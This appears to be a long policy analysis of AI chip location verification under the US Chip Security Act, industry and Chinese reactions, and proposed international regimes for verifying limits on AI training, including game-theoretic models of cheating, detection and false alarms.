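Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared five ways to check a chip's location: in-person inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only in-person inspections and geolocation by ping met all four criteria, and that the other methods all fell short on security. The CSET team recommends that the government at first accept any method that meets the criteria.

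They then compared the two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result doesn't depend on one favorable set of assumptions, but it also doesn't show that pings catch most smugglers. Feldgoise says that pinging has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. He would reserve inspections for following up suspicious results.

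Pinging would add almost nothing to a developer's compliance overhead. Checking 20 million chips once a day would take about 230 exchanges a second worldwide, which an ordinary web service could handle, and the chips would lose no noticeable computing time. IAPS concluded that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap to introduce soon. Securing the keys against a skilled attacker would cost more.

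The loss of privacy also looks small, at least for cloud companies. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that pings reveal only a chip's approximate region and nothing about its models or data. It adds that chip operators already track more revealing things, such as each chip's power use and temperature. This is a fair answer to a cloud company worried about its customers, but it doesn't satisfy the owner of a secret datacenter, who may need to hide even the approximate region.

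On-site audits reveal more, but the committee's version of the bill doesn't make them very demanding. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. She worries that owners would move incriminating items before the auditors came. If chips had been smuggled out, the owner would instead have to hide their absence. Advance notice would give the owner time to borrow replacements, which could work unless the auditors checked serial numbers.

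### From a 180-day deadline to the defense bill

In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he planned to have regulators require chip tracking and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance chips to have "chip security mechanisms," such as periodic check-ins with a server, before they are exported. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The sponsors argue that the government can't enforce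 export limits if it loses track of the chips after the first sale. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the bill for the same reason.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a weaker version. Rehman compares its deadlines with those of the original.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
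| Exporters must report chips they cannot account for | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Government must assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that the government finds appropriate | It must require them | It may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

Under the later text, stronger protections might not arrive until four years after the act becomes law. If the stock of AI chips keeps tripling every year, it will be 81 times as large by then.

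Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. She cites no direct evidence, but the changes fit the industry's complaints. Extra time reduces the cost of redesigning products and the risk of shipping something untested. Changing "must" to "may" lets the government drop a mechanism that proves too expensive or drives buyers away. The committee also asked only for techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law, which largely answers the complaint that the act demands the impossible. These changes do little for an owner who wants to keep a site secret, because the exporter must still be able to show that the chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country.

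GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) lists 9 Senate sponsors and 33 House sponsors for the bill as of February 2026. GeoComply sells location technology and would profit from the law, as would Multibeam and Fortaegis, which joined it in a letter to congressional leaders that June. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying NBC, reports that the three companies promised faster export approvals and larger chip sales.

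The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that removed a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defense bill. Attaching a measure to the defense bill improves its chances because Congress passes one nearly every year.

In late 2026, a scandal changed the politics of chip location tracking. Lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over possible smuggling, and the firm denies wrongdoing. On December 3, the day of Huang's Senate hearing, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed Politico's report that Scott had signaled support for the chip bills for the first time. The Business Times reports that his approval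 as chairman allowed lawmakers to include them in the defense bill.

The House's December 8 text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains the Chip Security Act and two other export bills. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the package was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Negotiators had worked on the package since the spring, so the March text of the Chip Security Act is only a guide to its terms.

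### What chipmakers said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and its rival AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and feared they would reduce exports. Lost exports are the larger cost, because a ping takes only milliseconds, but a foreign customer who distrusts it may buy from a company outside the US.

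In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, adding that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tons and that buyers policed themselves (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). In December 2026, he told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, but he still maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

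Foster says Nvidia was more accommodating in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had never put anything in writing but responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm this.

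This is one sponsor's memory of conversations about his own bill, so it is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's products support it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across datacenters and could show which country they are in. The association's claim can still be partly true, because Nvidia's ability to locate its newest chips doesn't mean that every exporter could do so for every covered product. It was reasonable in March to call a worldwide mandate "untested", but much harder to defend calling the simplest version "infeasible", and the CSET findings count against that label.

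On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool then covered over 100,000 chips, a tiny share of those in use. It is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so price can't have kept customers away. Nvidia describes it as a way for customers to verify where their products are for government audits. That helps honest customers who need to prove where their chips are, but smugglers will avoid the tool if they can.

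Three days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling on its own and that industry and government had to work together. Nvidia had thus accepted location checks in principle for some foreign customers shortly before Congress was due to vote on them. A voluntary program lets the company choose which customers to cover and how strictly to check them, whereas the act would give those decisions to the Commerce Department.

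### Beijing's suspicion of backdoors

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and pointed to US lawmakers' call for tracking. The Chip Security Act had been introduced about two months earlier, and no tracking requirement was in force.

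Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches, because hackers would exploit them. This argument helped Nvidia by reassuring Chinese customers and giving American legislators a security reason not to require changes to the chips.

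Reber's argument is strong against a kill switch but weaker against a ping, because a chip that signs a random number gives the server no way to read its memory or stop its work. But a foreign buyer has to take that on trust. An American company supplies the firmware that answers pings and can update it, and the buyer can't easily prove that the firmware does nothing else. American officials gave China more to worry about by showing interest in building location tracking into chips, which Tom's Hardware describes in *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) proposed licenses that expire after a set time.

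CAIS Action Fund is right that location verification doesn't require a kill switch. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate. A Chinese official deciding whether to depend on these chips for a decade has to consider both the current bill and the planned one.

A feature that one state requires can therefore make a chip unsellable in another. If the US bans exports of chips without location tracking and China bans imports of chips with it, no version of the chip can legally be sold from the US to China. An off switch wouldn't solve this, because it would defeat the purpose of the US requirement, and China might not trust the switch to work. Secrecy causes a similar conflict even when no one suspects a backdoor. A military site may keep its computers off the internet, so a chip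 there couldn't respond to location pings. Its silence would trigger a report or, under a licensing scheme, the chip would eventually stop working. On-site audits would avoid the need for a connection, but the site would have to admit an American inspector.

It is unclear how much tracking would contribute to a Chinese refusal to buy American chips, since China has other reasons to avoid them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, does not appear to have changed China's drive to build its own. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had approved only limited imports. China was restricting these imports when the act was not yet law. The backdoor complaint may be partly a bargaining tool and partly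 a way to help Chinese chipmakers, although neither motive makes the security concern false.

Buyers elsewhere could benefit more from the act. CAIS Action Fund argues that a government that can locate chips can safely approve more exports. The alternative is tighter licensing, which has already begun. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring new licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher risk of diversion. A Malaysian datacenter operator might willingly let its chips answer location pings in exchange for an easier license. But none of the provisions Rehman quotes requires the department to offer that exchange, so for now buyers have only the campaigners' prediction that more exports would be approved.

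### Rules from one side

The United States can impose location checks because it has power over the companies that design most of the chips. A foreign buyer can refuse the chips but has no say in the terms. The bill applies only to chips sent abroad, so the United States would accept no checks on its own datacenters. The bill's progress is therefore weak evidence of whether two rival states would let each other locate their chips, especially at military sites. China would also have to put the feature into chips made by its own companies, which the bill doesn't cover.

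The technology would also be harder to secure against a government than against smugglers, the act's main targets. Smugglers may lack the equipment to extract a key from a chip, but a government could probably do it. Two rivals would also have to agree on who runs the servers, because whoever runs them learns where the chips are and could record false times. If each side used only servers on its own soil, most would be too far away to distinguish between sites. An American server 1,000 kilometers from a Chinese datacenter could at best confirm that the chip was within 1,000 kilometers. To check a declared address, each state would need permission to put equipment near the other's datacenters.

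The act's record-keeping provision may be its most useful part for a later treaty. Rehman notes that the committee's text lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. She wants to make the record compulsory, partly because treaty inspectors could use it. Even a complete record would omit every chip that American companies keep in the United States, which are the chips a rival country would ask about first.

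## Why governments and companies would join and stay

The United States can impose location checks on foreign buyers of its chips, but no government can force a rival great power to let it verify training. Shavit accepts that his system will be adopted only if it benefits everyone needed to run it. He describes what chipmakers, AI companies, governments and the public would each gain, and events since 2023 provide some evidence of how realistic those gains are.

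### What each party is promised

Chipmakers and cloud companies would regain lost markets. Shavit argues that governments that cannot tell harmful training from harmless training will ban chip sales to countries they distrust, and that proof of how buyers use the chips could let them lift the bans. He was right about the bans. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States was controlling exports of high-end chips to over a dozen countries, and that these controls affected harmless uses as well as military ones.

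Nobody has yet tested whether verification would reopen a market. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China without any such system, and Beijing then limited imports. A chipmaker regains a market only if the buyer's government wants the chips too. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus in China that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. If so, the market that verification could reopen shrinks the longer the bans last.

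Verified rules would keep careful AI developers from losing out to careless ones. Shavit thinks some companies would prefer not to build a certain capability but expect a less scrupulous rival to build it anyway. A verified rule would bind both. As evidence of competitive pressure, Baker and colleagues cite leading companies that fell short of their commitments to invest in safety, published safety frameworks without firm commitments, or rushed products to market. We don't know whether verified rules would have changed this, and a company that profits from having no limits won't ask for them. Shavit suggests that willing companies could start by publishing hashes of their training transcripts. This would show that the method works, but not that the companies had declared every model they trained.

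Governments that joined would learn whether their rivals were keeping to agreed limits. Shavit expects even a small group of countries to benefit, because each could reassure the others and make them less likely to act recklessly. No government has this assurance today, and fear of falling behind has weakened regulation at home. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that American technology lobbyists turned back a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. These cases are good evidence that governments need assurance about their rivals, but they don't show that governments would accept inspectors to get it.

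The public would gain some oversight of companies that own huge numbers of chips, but this is the least fulfilled of the promised benefits. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report very large clusters, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari finds that the American, European and British approaches all relied on companies' self-reported figures, without an independent technical check.

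Verification could also leave the public uninformed. If the trusted cluster releases only a pass or fail result, citizens have to trust the regulator who receives it. They would learn more under one of Baker and colleagues' example rules, which would require developers to publish the training compute and test results of every frontier model.

### Why restraint has to be mutual

A country that limits its own AI development gains little safety if others continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the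 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 5, and the other loses 5. Each state that races also creates a danger, such as an AI system that nobody can control, and A and B each lose 4 as a result.

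| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −9, B: 1 |
| A races | A: 1, B: −9 | A: −8, B: −8 |

A and B are each better off by 1 if they race, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and lose 8 each, although they would lose nothing if both held back. If only A holds back, its loss from the danger drops from 8 to 4, but it loses another 5 by falling behind.

Verification can change the choice, because a state caught cheating loses the agreement. Suppose that complying costs *c*, that undetected cheating gains *g*, and that each state loses *L* if the agreement collapses into a race. An undetected cheater still pays *c*, since it has to look compliant. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, complying is the better choice when

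*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L* − *c*)

as long as *c* is smaller than *L*. If *c* is larger, the state does better by leaving openly.

| Situation | *g* | *L* | *c* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above, with cheap compliance | 1 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Expensive compliance | 1 | 8 | 5 | 25% |
| Racing alone brings an advantage of 10 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 46% |
| The state thinks the danger is half as large | 3 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
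| Half the danger and expensive compliance | 3 | 4 | 5 | The state leaves |

A government's view of the danger can matter as much as the skill of the inspectors. A state that takes the danger seriously will accept high costs and fairly weak inspections that a skeptical one would reject. Baker and colleagues think that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could change governments' views quickly. They point to the international cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

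Suspicion also makes cheating more tempting, because a state has less to lose if the agreement may already be broken. If compliance costs nothing, an 11% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that is sure its rival is honest. If the state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is already cheating, the required chance of detection rises to 22%, and at 80% it rises to 56%.

The example covers a single round. A state that expects decades of benefit from an agreement has more to lose, so weaker inspections might be enough to deter it from cheating. But a state that expects a permanent advantage from winning the race may not care whether the agreement survives.

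### False alarms and ambiguous findings

An agreement can also collapse when nobody has cheated. If six fairly accurate layers of verification together have a 6% chance of wrongly accusing an honest state in any given year, that state has a 46% chance of being wrongly accused at least once in ten years. An agreement that ended at the first accusation would have about even odds of lasting a decade.

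Most alarms might be false. If a state cheats in one year out of twenty, and the checks catch it 80% of the time, an alarm has a 41% chance of being correct. Waiting for a second, independent set of checks to agree would raise this to 90% and cut false accusations to about one every 280 years. The chance of catching a real violation would fall from 80% to 64%, but that would still deter cheating in every case above where the state stays in. Giving up some detection to avoid false alarms is therefore worthwhile, as long as the second set of checks is independent.

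Nobody knows how often software that detects AI training would be wrong in practice. Ansari reports that such software has identified training with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs, from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. If it wrongly flagged 5% of other jobs, a datacenter running 10,000 of them would produce 500 false alarms. Ansari found no published false alarm rate for detection from power use alone.

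Baker and colleagues propose five increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence. The Verifier would first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of technical experts. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a body in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms agreements.

If the answers don't settle the matter, the Verifier can investigate the suspicious site, company or group of employees more closely, with more samples, interviews and re-runs than it could carry out everywhere. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount all the material at a facility. The inconvenience of a closer investigation gives the Prover a reason to keep good records.

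The next response gives up some confidentiality. Tests could report more than a pass or fail, and more people could read the Prover's records, starting with its own employees and extending, if necessary, to inspectors who read its code. The parties would have to agree beforehand how much could be revealed, and to whom.

In extreme cases, the Verifier could demand that the Prover turn off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, a month's pause wastes $500 per chip, or $50 million for a cluster of 100,000, not counting lost revenue. The pause would stop a violation on those chips but not on hidden ones. A rival could raise an alarm just to slow a competitor, so the parties would be wise to require evidence from more than one source.

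The last option is a partial penalty, or a full penalty applied with some probability. This would discourage a state from splitting a serious violation into many small ones that inspectors couldn't prove. Such penalties would sometimes hit an honest state, so they would have to be small enough that the state would still prefer to stay in the agreement. Baker and colleagues don't settle which organization would make these decisions, which is probably the first thing two rival states would dispute.

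### Better methods and unequal burdens

An agreement that works when the parties sign it can stop working as technology changes. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps in training methods than about steady improvement. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. After another such jump, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to prevent the same capabilities. Governments would at least be able to see steady progress making the agreement unstable, but they might get little notice of a jump.

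Each cut in the limit also requires verifiers to find smaller hidden sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from these figures that around a million would remain unaccounted for. They conclude that other countries could not rule out the existence of an actively hidden state cluster with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. As the limit falls, a hidden cluster of a given size becomes more useful, and cheating becomes both more rewarding and harder to detect.

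The same limit can burden one party much more than another. A country that leads in AI gives up its lead, while a country that is behind gives up only the chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. Rules can also burden companies unequally. A fixed compliance cost of $10 million is 1% of a $1 billion compute budget but 20% of a $50 million one, so large developers could come to favor rules that drive out small competitors.

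Countries without many AI chips would have little to limit and little reason to help with enforcement. Their participation still matters because someone could hide chips on their territory. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. Access to leading models would be one incentive to join. Baker and colleagues point out that verification could confirm that a country was receiving the model it had been promised rather than a weaker substitute.

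### A narrow regime and a near-total halt

Baker and colleagues describe a regime that covers only large-scale AI projects. They leave the rules to negotiators, who might require safety tests, restrict military models or halt work on a model while its risks are unmanageable.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its own, far stricter rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and required approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would ban another training run that large.

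Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 30% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take more than six years to reach the banned level but less than a month to reach the level that requires approval. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. If the annex included high-end gaming cards, about 50 of them in one room could exceed the limit.

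At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft's measures also include tamper-proof cameras and kill switches. If inspectors could not verify what chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. These restrictions could last for decades.

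| Requirement | Baker and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models, data and code | Tests run on trusted machines and release as little information as possible | Inspectors work beside the chips, with an acknowledged risk of leaks |
| Keeping datacenters secret | The Verifier must know of every large cluster, and most technical methods need devices inside | Monitored facilities hold every cluster above 16 H100s, including military ones |
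| Low cost | Large operators pay for equipment and re-runs, and development continues | Members also give up frontier training, perhaps for decades |
| Resistance to state cheating | Six layers, three of them mostly unbuilt | Physical access, cameras and intelligence services, but much smaller sites to find |
| Leaving small users alone | Exempts anyone with fewer than thousands of chips | Exempts groups of up to 16 H100s and runs below 10²² FLOP, but restricts some research |
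| Power to switch chips off | Emergency pauses, and approval by several parties for enforcement through hardware | Chips stay off if inspectors cannot verify their use |

The best argument for the narrow regime is that the parties would give up the least. Companies could keep developing and selling AI, so they and their governments would have less reason to leave. The regime could also start with whistleblowers and interviews and add devices later. Its main difficulty is that inspectors have to find out what a training run contained without seeing its secrets, and much of the technology for that doesn't exist.

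Scher and colleagues could argue that a near-total halt is easier to verify. Inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether a large training run was dangerous, because any run above the limit would be a violation. The draft also presumes that unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent. Baker and colleagues agree that a ban on certain development needs less checking than rules on everything a datacenter does. The draft's restrictions on research would also slow the improvements in methods that undermine other agreements. And if there is a 10% chance of human extinction, which the draft treats as unacceptable, even very large sacrifices would be justified.

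The halt is weakest at finding secret sites, because a cluster that fits in a shipping container could reach the banned level in a year. The larger obstacle for now is that only governments that share the draft's estimate of the danger would accept what they would have to give up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The narrow regime is a more realistic start, and it would leave governments with inspectors and equipment they could use if they later decided on a halt.

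### Two surveys of the available methods

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records and rough power monitoring are available today. The mechanisms that a treaty needs most, including compute meters on chips, cryptographic proofs of training and enforcement built into hardware, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. Counting from the survey's publication, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034, so governments that signed an agreement now would have to rely on people and simple equipment for most of its first decade. Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated in a few firms much longer than these mechanisms take to become widespread.

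Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and asked at what cluster size each kind of measure stops working, but did not rate readiness. The proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. As the limit on cluster size falls, the search for hidden chips fails first. Monitoring known chips is more manageable because an operator can cut the power to the whole site if everything else fails. They think better monitoring would let permitted work continue, which would make governments more willing to join.

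Their analysis explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they say may stop a regime before technical limits do. It also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what would happen after someone detected a violation. It can show where enforcement would fail once countries had joined, but not whether they would join.

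### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They scheduled a session of the dialogue for November and also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

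ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese governments' descriptions of the dialogue and the channel. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The descriptions mention neither limits on AI development nor verification.

The leaders met again in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. President Donald Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will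 work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

So neither government announced any verification. Monitoring AI chips would also do little to verify the military pledge, because a training run doesn't show whether an officer will have to approve a strike. The incident channel may be more useful to a later agreement. Governments could use it to ask about suspicious findings and clear up false alarms, although it gives neither side a way to check the other's answers. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons nine years later.
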